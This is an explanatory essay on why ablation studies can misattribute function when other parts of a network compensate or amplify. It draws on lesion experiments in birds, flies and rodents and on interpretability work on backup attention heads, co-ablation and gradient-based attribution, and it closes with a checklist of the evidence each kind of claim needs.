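An adult male zebra finch sings one song with very little variation, which makes damage and recovery easy to see. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently muted some inhibitory neurons in HVC, a brain area the birds need for singing. They used a virus to deliver part of the tetanus toxin, which lets a neuron fire but blocks its signals to others.

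The song was unchanged for a day or two, presumably while the toxin built up. It began to break down 2 to 5 days after the injection, and by day 10 it did not resemble the original at all. Its structure started to return around day 40 to 50, and by about day 70 the birds were singing nearly the same song as before.

In night-time recordings at around day 70, neurons in HVC fired less than in untreated birds, while neurons in RA, the motor area that HVC drives, fired more. The birds were not singing during these recordings, so the activity that produces the song may have been closer to normal. Even so, the circuit had evidently settled into a new state that could produce the original song.

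On day 25, Torok and colleagues found about three times the usual number of microglia in HVC. Microglia are immune cells that help reshape connections during development. Their number was back to normal by day 90. The temporary increase fits the idea that the circuit rewired itself, but it could equally have been a response to the damage.

Peer reviewers of a later version, *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, raised two problems with the evidence. The researchers had not confirmed by microscopy that the toxin reached only inhibitory neurons. They also reported that songs recovered in birds without LMAN, an area finches need for learning by trial and error, but supported this with example recordings instead of measurements. One reviewer compared the result with an earlier experiment by Wang et al. (2024), which disturbed excitatory neurons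 in HVC and found that song also recovered, even without practice. Relearning by trial and error may therefore not be necessary for this kind of recovery.

### Compensation that works in only one direction

Two nodes that do similar work may be unable to replace each other. In fruit fly larvae, two types of motor neuron, Ib and Is, drive the same muscle. In *Synaptic Plasticity Induced by Differential Manipulation of Tonic and Phasic Motoneurons*, Aponte-Santiago, Ormerod and colleagues (2020) measured the muscle's electrical response to each. The response was 11.8 millivolts for Ib alone, 12.4 for Is alone, and 24.2 for both together.

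They then used a gene that makes cells self-destruct to kill one type of neuron or the other as the larvae developed. With Is gone, the response to Ib rose to 15.4 millivolts, which restored between a quarter and a third of what Is had supplied. The rise was about 31%, although the paper gives 24%, and it was only borderline significant. With Ib gone, the surviving Is neurons didn't respond more strongly than before.

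This distorts the ranking from single ablations. In the figures above, removing Is reduces the response by 24.2 − 15.4 = 8.8 millivolts, while removing Ib reduces it by the full 11.8. Ib therefore looks more important, even though Is supplied slightly more of the response in the intact animal.

The interaction of the two neurons is 24.2 − 8.8 − 11.8 = 3.6 millivolts, which is exactly how much Ib compensated. But the formula is symmetric in the two neurons, so which one compensated can be identified only by other means, such as measuring each surviving neuron's own response.

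Compensation also depended on how the researchers disabled the Is neuron. When they silenced it with tetanus toxin but left it in place, the Ib neuron grew about 28% more sites for releasing its chemical signal, from 314 to 403 on average, yet the muscle's response did not increase. When they killed Is, Ib released more signal from the same number of sites. Aponte-Santiago and colleagues suggest that the physical presence of the silent neuron changes the signals that trigger compensation. Choosing between silencing and killing a neuron is the biological counterpart to choosing a replacement value in an ablation.

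### When the survivors lose activity too

Neurons that excite one another can make a loss worse. This is easiest to see by changing one sign in the ten-unit loop from the earlier section. There, the summed output S inhibited every unit. Suppose that it now excites them weakly, so each of n units fires at

r = 1 + 0.08S

Adding up the equation for all the units gives

S = n / (1 − 0.08n)

With ten units, the sum S is 50 and each unit fires at 5. Removing one unit cuts the sum to 45 at first. The other nine then receive less excitation and slow down, until each fires at 3.6 and the sum settles at 32. Removing a unit that supplied 10% of the output has therefore reduced the output by 36%.

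Researchers used a laser to kill 10 to 20 neurons that respond to touch, less than 5% of the total, in the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. The spared neurons' responses to touch fell markedly. The experiment tested a prediction from a computer model, which had suggested that touch neurons amplify one another's signals and that a group with strong amplification should be sensitive to the loss of a few members.

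Noda and colleagues note that their own results were similar, in that neurons that had responded to sound before the ablation often stopped responding, possibly because they had relied on the ablated neurons. Amplification and compensation can therefore occur in the same tissue, with activity lost on the first day and new neurons beginning to respond over the next few days.

Amplification can also occur between areas. In *Cortical circuitry mediating interareal touch signal amplification*, researchers destroyed the patch of one touch area, vS1, that serves a single whisker. Responses to that whisker fell in a second area, vS2, but responses to a neighbouring whisker did not. This drop alone could mean only that vS1 passes signals on to vS2, but the researchers had also found that vS2 strengthens responses in vS1. Together, the two results suggest that the areas form an amplifying loop.

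When ablating a node has a larger total effect than direct effect, the node and others may excite each other, but it can also mean that later nodes depended on the ablated node's signal. Researchers can distinguish the two by checking whether the ablated node receives any signal back from the nodes that lost activity.

### Sudden silencing can disturb other areas

Silencing one area can also have a large immediate effect because the sudden change disrupts another, healthy area. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues demonstrated this in rats and zebra finches in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015).

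In one study, rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex with the drug muscimol severely disrupted the timing and paw movements of five trained rats. Brief stimulation of the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, even though it was too weak to move a resting rat. Yet rats that had lost a much larger part of the motor cortex could still perform the skill 5 to 10 days later, without any practice in between. One rat that underwent both procedures failed the task under the lowest dose of muscimol but performed it normally 10 days after a permanent lesion.

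In finches, an area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC. Silencing Nif on both sides with muscimol made the birds' song resemble a young bird's babbling. But birds with permanent Nif lesions sang normally when they resumed singing two days after surgery.

Otchy and colleagues investigated what happened in those two days by recording from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current. They analysed the four of eleven birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side. HVC's resting activity fell sharply, then recovered over several hours. The birds sang again after about 1.3 hours, but some songs were badly distorted. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and by the third, HVC's activity pattern had changed no more than it normally drifts.

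The researchers modelled HVC as a chain of neurons in which each group triggers the next. In the model, losing the input from Nif leaves many neurons just short of their firing threshold, so the chain runs slowly and often stops early. If each neuron then becomes easier to excite, the chain works again. The birds sang more slowly and broke off more songs just after the lesion, as the model predicted, though the researchers don't rule out other mechanisms.

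Otchy and colleagues conclude that Nif is permissive for the song, meaning that HVC needs Nif's input from moment to moment but gets no essential information from it. An instructive area would supply information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. After Nif was lost, HVC recovered its own ability to work rather than taking over Nif's job as a backup would.

This makes the monkey experiment harder to interpret. The bias appeared when LIP was silenced and faded while LIP was still silent, which fits two explanations. LIP may normally contribute to the decision, and other neurons learned to replace it, as Jeurissen and colleagues believe. Or the sudden loss of LIP may have disturbed another area, which then recalibrated.

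Jeurissen and colleagues point to earlier evidence that stimulating LIP neurons associated with one target makes monkeys choose that target slightly more often. This effect is more specific than the general disruption in the rats, so it favours a real contribution, but it doesn't show that LIP alone makes that contribution. They treat the two experiments as warnings that an effect doesn't prove the silenced area performs the function, and that the absence of an effect doesn't rule it out.

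### Simulated decisions, and models with fixed weights

Compensation by intact pathways is difficult to separate from new learning in an animal, because both can happen during the same session. Bredenberg, Savin and Kiani (2024), in *Recurrent neural circuits overcome partial inactivation by compensation and re-learning*, separated them in simulation. They trained recurrent networks to make perceptual decisions, then inactivated some of the units. By controlling how complex and how plastic the networks were, they found that inactivating units that take part in a decision may do little harm, either because the intact pathways in a sufficiently complex network compensate or because a plastic network keeps learning from feedback while the units are inactive. They also report that inactivation had weaker effects in networks with a distributed architecture.

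The size of an inactivation's effect could be predicted from the network's phase plane, a map of how its activity moves from each possible state. The activity is like a ball rolling over a landscape with two valleys, one for each choice. If inactivation flattens a valley, the network can no longer make that choice. If it only makes the slopes gentler, the ball may still end up in the right valley.

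Whether an experimenter notices the second kind of change depends on the behaviour being measured, and part of their framework deals with which features of behaviour are most sensitive. Choice alone can be a poor measure. Suppose a network gains 1 unit of evidence per step and responds when it reaches 10. If inactivation halves the rate, the network still makes the same choice, but its reaction time doubles from 10 steps to 20.

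Bredenberg and colleagues developed a Functional Integrity Index, which measures how much an inactivation has altered the network's computation. In their simulations, the index predicted how much the inactivation would disrupt behaviour. The index is easier to apply to an artificial network, where researchers can read every unit's activity, than to a brain.

Only some of the recoveries in animals have a counterpart in a trained model whose weights stay fixed.

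| Recovery | Time in animals | Likely cause | Possible in one run with fixed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions after suppression of a motion area | Within a trial | Activity of remaining neurons | Yes |
| Decisions after silencing of LIP | About 30 minutes, and over sessions | Unknown, perhaps changed connections | Only if the model can still use earlier trials |
| Activity in HVC after loss of Nif | Hours to days | More excitable neurons | No |
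| Map of sounds | 3 days | Changed connections and inhibition | No |
| Song after muting of inhibitory neurons | About 70 days | A reorganised circuit | No |

The second row is qualified because a recurrent network can carry information between trials in its activity, and a language model can do so if the earlier trials are in its prompt. Either could then adjust without changing its weights. This can't happen if each trial is a separate run, as in most ablation studies.

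The Sprague effect doesn't depend on learning, since it occurred in the Space Invaders network with fixed weights. One-sided compensation and mutual excitation can also occur with fixed weights, although mutual excitation requires a loop.

Ablation can also cause off-target effects in a model, but the model does not recover from them as an animal can. The attention head from the first section, which always adds 100, resembles Nif because later layers may rely on its constant output. If a researcher sets the head to zero, those layers may fail and will not recover, because nothing in the model recalibrates them. Mean ablation avoids this problem, but an experimenter who injects muscimol has no equivalent method.

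Relearning becomes relevant again when engineers remove part of a model and then continue training it. The damage just after the removal may overstate what the model has permanently lost, as it did for the finches without Nif. If performance later returns, the retrained model may be producing its old answers in a new way, so an explanation of how the original worked may no longer apply to it.

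## What should an attribution study check before it assigns a function?

An attribution study should check whether other nodes responded to the ablation before it assigns a function to the ablated node. Most of the checks below compare two experiments whose results would agree if nothing else in the network had changed. The checks apply to trained models with fixed weights, and the compute they need is measured in runs. One run passes all the test prompts through the model once, so ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads separately takes 144 runs.

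### Compare direct and total effects

The researcher records an intact run and calculates what each node adds directly to the answer's logit, then measures each node's total effect by ablating it and letting the later nodes recompute their outputs. A node needs more investigation if its total effect is much smaller than its direct effect or has the opposite sign. One intact run supplies the direct effects of all the nodes, so most of the compute goes to the ablations, which take one run per node.

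Comparing a node's direct and total effects can miss compensation when the node acts only through later nodes. Suppose head H sends a name to head K, which writes it to the output, and a backup head sends K the same name whenever H is ablated. H's direct and total effects are both zero, as they would be for a head that does nothing. To detect the compensation, the researcher has to compare what H contributes to K's input with how much K's activity changes when H is ablated.

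### Freeze a few later nodes at a time

Freezing all the later nodes gives the direct effect, while freezing a few at a time shows where the model restored the loss. If S is the set of ablated nodes, Gong and colleagues define the repair carried by a later node u as

repair(u) = score with S removed − score with S removed and u frozen

It makes sense to freeze the normalisation divisors first because they rescale every remaining contribution. The next step is to freeze whole layers, and then single nodes in the layers that matter. Each test takes one run.

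A large value doesn't prove that u is a backup. After removing the name movers from GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues froze several sets of eight heads. Freezing the known backups lowered the margin between the two names by 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that a gradient method ranked highest, none of them a known backup, lowered it by 1.36. Some of these may have been counterweights, and freezing a counterweight keeps its opposition in place. A frozen head also outputs its value from the intact run, which may be inconsistent with the rest of the ablated run.

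### Remove nodes together

If two nodes can replace each other, removing both should do more damage than the total from removing each one separately. The researcher can test this by removing each node alone and then both, and repeating the procedure with random sets of the same size from the same layers. Otherwise, a large joint effect might only mean that the model breaks down when it loses that many nodes. The order of removal also matters, because removing a backup does more damage once the main node is gone, while removing a node that only counteracts the main node then has no effect.

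Removing the main nodes gradually gives more information. Gong and colleagues scaled down the outputs of all three name movers together in steps of a quarter. The average damage from removing one of the eight backups rose steadily, from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. Random heads showed no such rise. This favours a proportional response over one with a threshold, at least on average over the eight heads. It covers half of the experiment proposed earlier for distinguishing the two. The other half would continue past removal to a signal for the wrong name.

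Testing one pair takes three runs, and even a small model has thousands of pairs, so the researcher needs a shortlist of pairs to test. As in the three-node network, joint ablation also can't show which of the two nodes produced the output in the intact model.

### Change the replacement value

An effect that appears only under zero ablation may come from the zeros. Repeating the ablations with means and resampled values is a cheap precaution. Optimal ablation, the method Li and Janson used to separate deletion from spoofing, goes further by searching for the least harmful constant:

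a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the node set to a, intact model)

L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the node's mean output and improve it by gradient descent, which reduces the loss in small steps. They prove that no replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than a*. A randomly drawn replacement does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best constant.

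On indirect object identification, optimal ablation's ranking of heads and MLP layers had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from prompts that contained different names. The correlation was about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Optimal ablation's search takes many forward and backward passes per node, so it suits a shortlist better than a first scan.

Optimal ablation, which replaces a node's output with the constant that does the least damage, can make compensation harder to notice. The search tends to select constants that the rest of the network can adapt to. Suppose node A outputs the answer x, which varies with the input, and a backup B outputs x − A. B then corrects for any constant that replaces A, and the measured damage is zero. A low score can therefore mean either that the node carries little information or that the model has a good backup.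 In this example, repeating the search with B frozen would distinguish the two, because no single constant matches every x and replacing A would cause damage.

### Remove a signal, then restore it

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts connections between nodes into three types by patching activations both to remove a signal and to restore it. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them.

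| Gate | Remove one input from a normal run | Restore one input to a run without the signal |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output falls | No change |
| OR | No change | Output rises |
| ADDER | Output falls | Output rises |

Most methods for finding circuits only remove signals, so they recover OR gates partially or not at all. Chen and colleagues search twice, once by removing signals and once by restoring them. Connections found only by removal belong to AND gates, those found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined different functions that the task needed together.

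Running two searches roughly doubles the computation required. Both must be equally strict, because an ADDER connection that falls below the cut-off in only one of them will look like part of an AND or OR gate. The proofs also assume that each gate feeds the output directly, and real nodes usually contribute by degrees rather than all or nothing.

The method can still miss a dormant backup. In the three-node network, the restoration search finds A, but both searches miss B because its normal output is 0 and restoring it changes nothing. Finding A is still useful because the researcher can then remove it and look for nodes that matter more without it.

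### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues automated that last step. The researcher supplies a starting set S of nodes to remove, and the method scores every other node u by how much its effect grows:

score(u) = E(effect of removing u once S is gone) − E(effect of removing u from the intact model)

Each effect is a list of changes, one for every logit. E turns this list into a single number. If vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities, then

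E(v) = average over prompts of the sum of pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

Subtracting v̄ removes any change that is the same for every logit, since such a change doesn't affect the probabilities. For example, if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, E is 1 when an ablation raises one logit by 2 and 0 when it raises both by 2.

The method needs one run of the intact model, one run without S, and two runs per candidate. When S is the three name movers, GPT-2 small has 141 candidates, so it needs 284 runs. These took 5.7 seconds with 48 prompts on a single GPU. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B took six minutes.

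Conditional co-ablation separated the eight known backup heads from the other 133 heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.941. The best of the standard attribution methods that Gong and colleagues applied to the intact model reached 0.665. On average, conditional co-ablation ranked about eight of the 133 other heads above a known backup, while the best standard method ranked about 45 above one. The top eight heads under conditional co-ablation included four of the known backups, and the top 20 included six.

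To test whether any similar damage would reveal the backups, Gong and colleagues scored 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the output. Removing these sets first, instead of the name movers, identified the backups with an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The method therefore depends on which heads the researcher removes first.

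Starting with one or two of the name movers worked as well as starting with all three. Adding unrelated heads to the three lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four. It is therefore better to start with a few reliable heads than to include doubtful ones. Conditional co-ablation doesn't find the starting heads itself, but large direct effects or the restoration test can suggest candidates.

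Gong and colleagues also tested whether the top eight heads completed the circuit. They measured how much removing the name movers lowered the margin in the full model and in the circuit alone. The difference between the two drops is the circuit's incompleteness. Adding the top eight heads reduced it from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup. A low incompleteness score therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the right heads.

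The score also favours nodes that already have a large effect, because E is the squared effect. A node whose effect grows from 0 to 1 scores 1, while a node whose effect grows from 2 to 3 scores 9 − 4 = 5. Dividing the two values of E instead of subtracting them raised the ROC-AUC to 0.984, but division fails for a perfectly dormant backup because its effect in the intact model is zero. Squaring also discards the sign, so a node that harms the answer more than before could score highly. Checking the sign of the change in the margin would detect this without extra runs.

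The evidence from other circuits is weaker. Over 12 tests with four kinds of starting set, the rank correlation between the score and the repair measured by freezing averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in 11. In eight other models, the selected heads did more joint damage with the starting set than random heads did, but heads chosen by a gradient method did slightly more on average than the selected heads.

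If a second backup responds only when the main node and the first backup are both ablated, the researcher has to add the first backup to S and search again. Gong and colleagues point out that the measurements from the intact model can be reused, so each extra round takes about one run per candidate.

### Gradient methods need the same checks

A large model can have too many nodes to ablate individually. On a 1,024-token prompt, for instance, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron values to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

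estimated effect = (replacement value − original value) × gradient

Attribution patching estimates each node's effect from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients for all nodes together. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that the estimate can be almost zero for a node with a real effect if the node's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

Suppose a node contributes 1 directly and a later layer restores 0.9 when the node is missing, so the total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the restoration by only 10%, giving 0.99, the estimated total effect falls to 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

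Their correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds the sizes of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In the example, blocking layer 5 gives 1, blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The result is 1.08 / 9 = 0.12, so the node no longer looks idle. Among the worst misses that GradDrop corrected, Kramár and colleagues found two nodes whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. A third node had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

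GIM, the method from Edin and colleagues, changes the gradient calculation in three ways. It flattens the attention weights, holds the normalisation divisors constant, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. For example, if three positions have attention scores 5, 5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for either of the first two scores is only about 0.0017, because the other position would make up for a change. Flattening the weights by halving all the scores before the softmax raises the gradient to about 0.019, leaving out a constant factor that is the same for every position. However, if all three positions had the same value, the gradient would be zero whatever the weights.

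Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It predicted the damage from removing many features together better than the other gradient methods they compared. This test suits redundancy because removing the top-ranked features together leaves fewer of them to compensate for one another.

Neither correction reliably finds a dormant backup, because both still score each node by its own output and gradients in the intact run, which can be the same for a backup and an idle node. Gong and colleagues found that GradDrop identified the known backups only slightly better than plain attribution patching, with a ROC-AUC of 0.665 against 0.650. Taking the difference between GradDrop scores before and after removing the name movers raised the ROC-AUC to 0.938, so most of the improvement came from the removal. For a large model, computing this difference could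 be a useful first scan, since it could take much less compute than ablating every candidate twice.

Other information from the intact run can also reveal backups. In the same experiments, the strength of each head's attention to the correct name identified the known backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.96. But a researcher would have to know what the backups do before choosing that measure.

These checks apply to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The study used attribution patching to rank neurons for each of 46 tasks involving language or formal, physical or social reasoning, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It then ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and tested the model on the other 45. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains.

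The large drops are good evidence that each domain needs those groups of neurons. Han and colleagues ablated the neurons together instead of relying on the gradients, and found similar results with mean and zero ablation. Their conclusion that the domains use largely separate neurons is less well supported, because it also depends on the small drops and on which neurons missed the top 0.1%. If several domains share neurons whose loss the model compensates for well, the gradients may rank those neurons too low. Freezing later nodes during the cross-domain ablations would show whether compensation hides larger effects. Conditional co-ablation could test whether the domains share backups.

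### Check what else the ablation removed

An ablation can also make a component look too important if removing the component also removes something that other parts of the network use. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, found an example in convolutional networks, which process a sequence through small sliding windows. The task was to decide which of two populations each stretch of a chromosome came from. Later blocks of layers widen the window, so they seem to be what lets the network use information from distant positions.

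Some of these networks normalise each value using averages over the whole sequence, which gives every position a summary of all the others. When the labels come in long runs, this summary provides most of the information that a wider window would. Each block has its own normalisation layers, so removing the blocks that widen the window also removes some of the layers that provide this summary.

Tian measured what the blocks contribute in two ways, by deleting them from a trained network and by training a network without them. On simulated chromosomes, deleting the blocks lowered accuracy by 0.351 and training without them lowered it by 0.042, a ratio of 8.3. On real human sequences, the ratio was 16.1. The next table compares five kinds of normalisation at one level of difficulty.

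| Averages used for normalisation | Loss by ablation | Loss by retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.374 | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |
| Fixed after training | 0.466 | 0.369 | 1.3 |
| Whole sequence, each channel | 0.417 | 0.042 | 9.8 |
| Whole sequence, groups of channels | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |

Tian concludes that ablation wrongly attributes the shared route's effect to the blocks. The comparison shows convincingly that the shared route matters, since only the normalisation differs between rows. But ablation does about the same damage in every row, leaving an accuracy of at most 0.59 where guessing would score 0.5. The ratio changes because the retrained networks can learn to use the summary instead of a wider window. So the trained networks may really have needed the blocks, even though the task didn't. Ablation and retraining test different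 things, and ablation alone can't show that a task requires a component.

Tian recommends repeating the attribution on a network whose normalisation doesn't span the sequence, which requires one extra training run. Ordinary transformers don't have this particular route because they normalise each position separately. More generally, a study should list everything that an ablation removes, since an ablation can cut a shared route just as a brain lesion can cut fibres that only pass through the damaged area.

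### Compare the circuit with the full model

Isolating a circuit from its model can also exaggerate the damage from ablation, because the circuit may not include the backups. Methods that search for small circuits make this more likely. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit that reproduces the intact model's output needs only one connection from each OR gate, so these methods will drop the rest.

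*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) proposes a test for such missing backups. The method splits a model's weights into simple pieces, keeps the few needed for some chosen inputs as the circuit, and puts everything else in a catch-all. The test removes a piece once from the circuit alone and once from the full model. If the damage is much larger in the circuit, the catch-all probably contains a backup. This requires one extra ablation per piece.

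They first tried the test on a toy model with a known answer. During training they randomly switched off one of its two attention layers, so each layer had to learn the same copying task. Their method missed many of the attention components, and the test detected that some were missing. In a small language model, the test also gave preliminary signs that a circuit for CSS, the code that styles web pages, was missing backups. It found no clear sign of missing backups in a different model's circuit for completing "import numpy as".

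Removing a node from both the full model and the circuit can reveal a backup, but this test is reliable only if the removal does almost no damage in the full model and measurable damage in the circuit. It could therefore miss a backup that makes up for half of the damage.

### Extract the circuit more than once

If either of two connections is enough, a search may keep one on the first run and the other on the next. The resulting circuits can then look different even though the model does the same thing.

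Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a task in which the model must copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They sorted tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control group. They searched for a circuit three times per group in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, which might suggest that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

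When the researchers tested each circuit on the other bands, however, the connections that seemed specific to one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands. As a positive control, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that each rule used different nodes. The same tests found different computations there, so the negative result on the copying task isn't just a failure of the method. The transfer test could still have missed advantages smaller than about 0.01 to 0.03 in accuracy, and the study didn't examine individual token positions or features within a node.

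A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections researchers keep when they test it. Keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen nodes, instead of only those the search selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The extra connections can make up for what the circuit lacks. A study should repeat the search several times, test each circuit on the other conditions, and keep only the selected connections during testing.

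### Match each claim to its evidence

None of these checks shows what a node computes. To show that, a researcher needs to predict a specific change in behaviour and then produce it. In a 12-block transformer, Vigouroux and Sharkey found pieces that seemed to link "numpy" to its usual abbreviation, "np", and "pandas" to "pd". They swapped the output directions of these pieces. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions elsewhere barely changed. Damage alone could not have made the model exchange the two abbreviations.

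Ablations alone can't rule out a loop, so a claim that a computation is feedforward also needs evidence about how the nodes are connected. For an artificial network, the code usually provides that evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| "The output needs this node" | The output gets worse when the researcher removes the node and lets later nodes respond. The drop appears with several replacement values and exceeds that for comparable random nodes. In a loop, the study states which passes the ablation covered. | A large direct effect, or a drop under zero ablation alone |
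| "This node is unused" | Removing the node does nothing on varied inputs, whether the likely main nodes are present or absent. Its direct effect is near zero, and restoring its signal has no effect. The claim covers only the inputs and combinations tested. | A small drop when the researcher removes only this node, or a gradient near zero |
| "This node computes X" | The node's output follows X even when X and similar quantities differ. Changing that output alters the model's behaviour in the way X predicts. | Any amount of damage from an ablation |
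| "This circuit is complete" | The circuit and the full model respond alike to further ablations, including joint ones. Searches by removal and by restoration find no missing connections, and single ablations do similar damage in both. | A match with the intact model's output, or a low incompleteness score for one ablation |
| "This computation is feedforward" | The code or wiring contains no route back to an earlier node, to the same weights on a later pass, or through generated text. If the wiring is unknown, recordings over time while removing each node in turn can provide evidence of a loop but can't rule one out. | A small lasting effect, or a one-way model that reproduces the ablation results |
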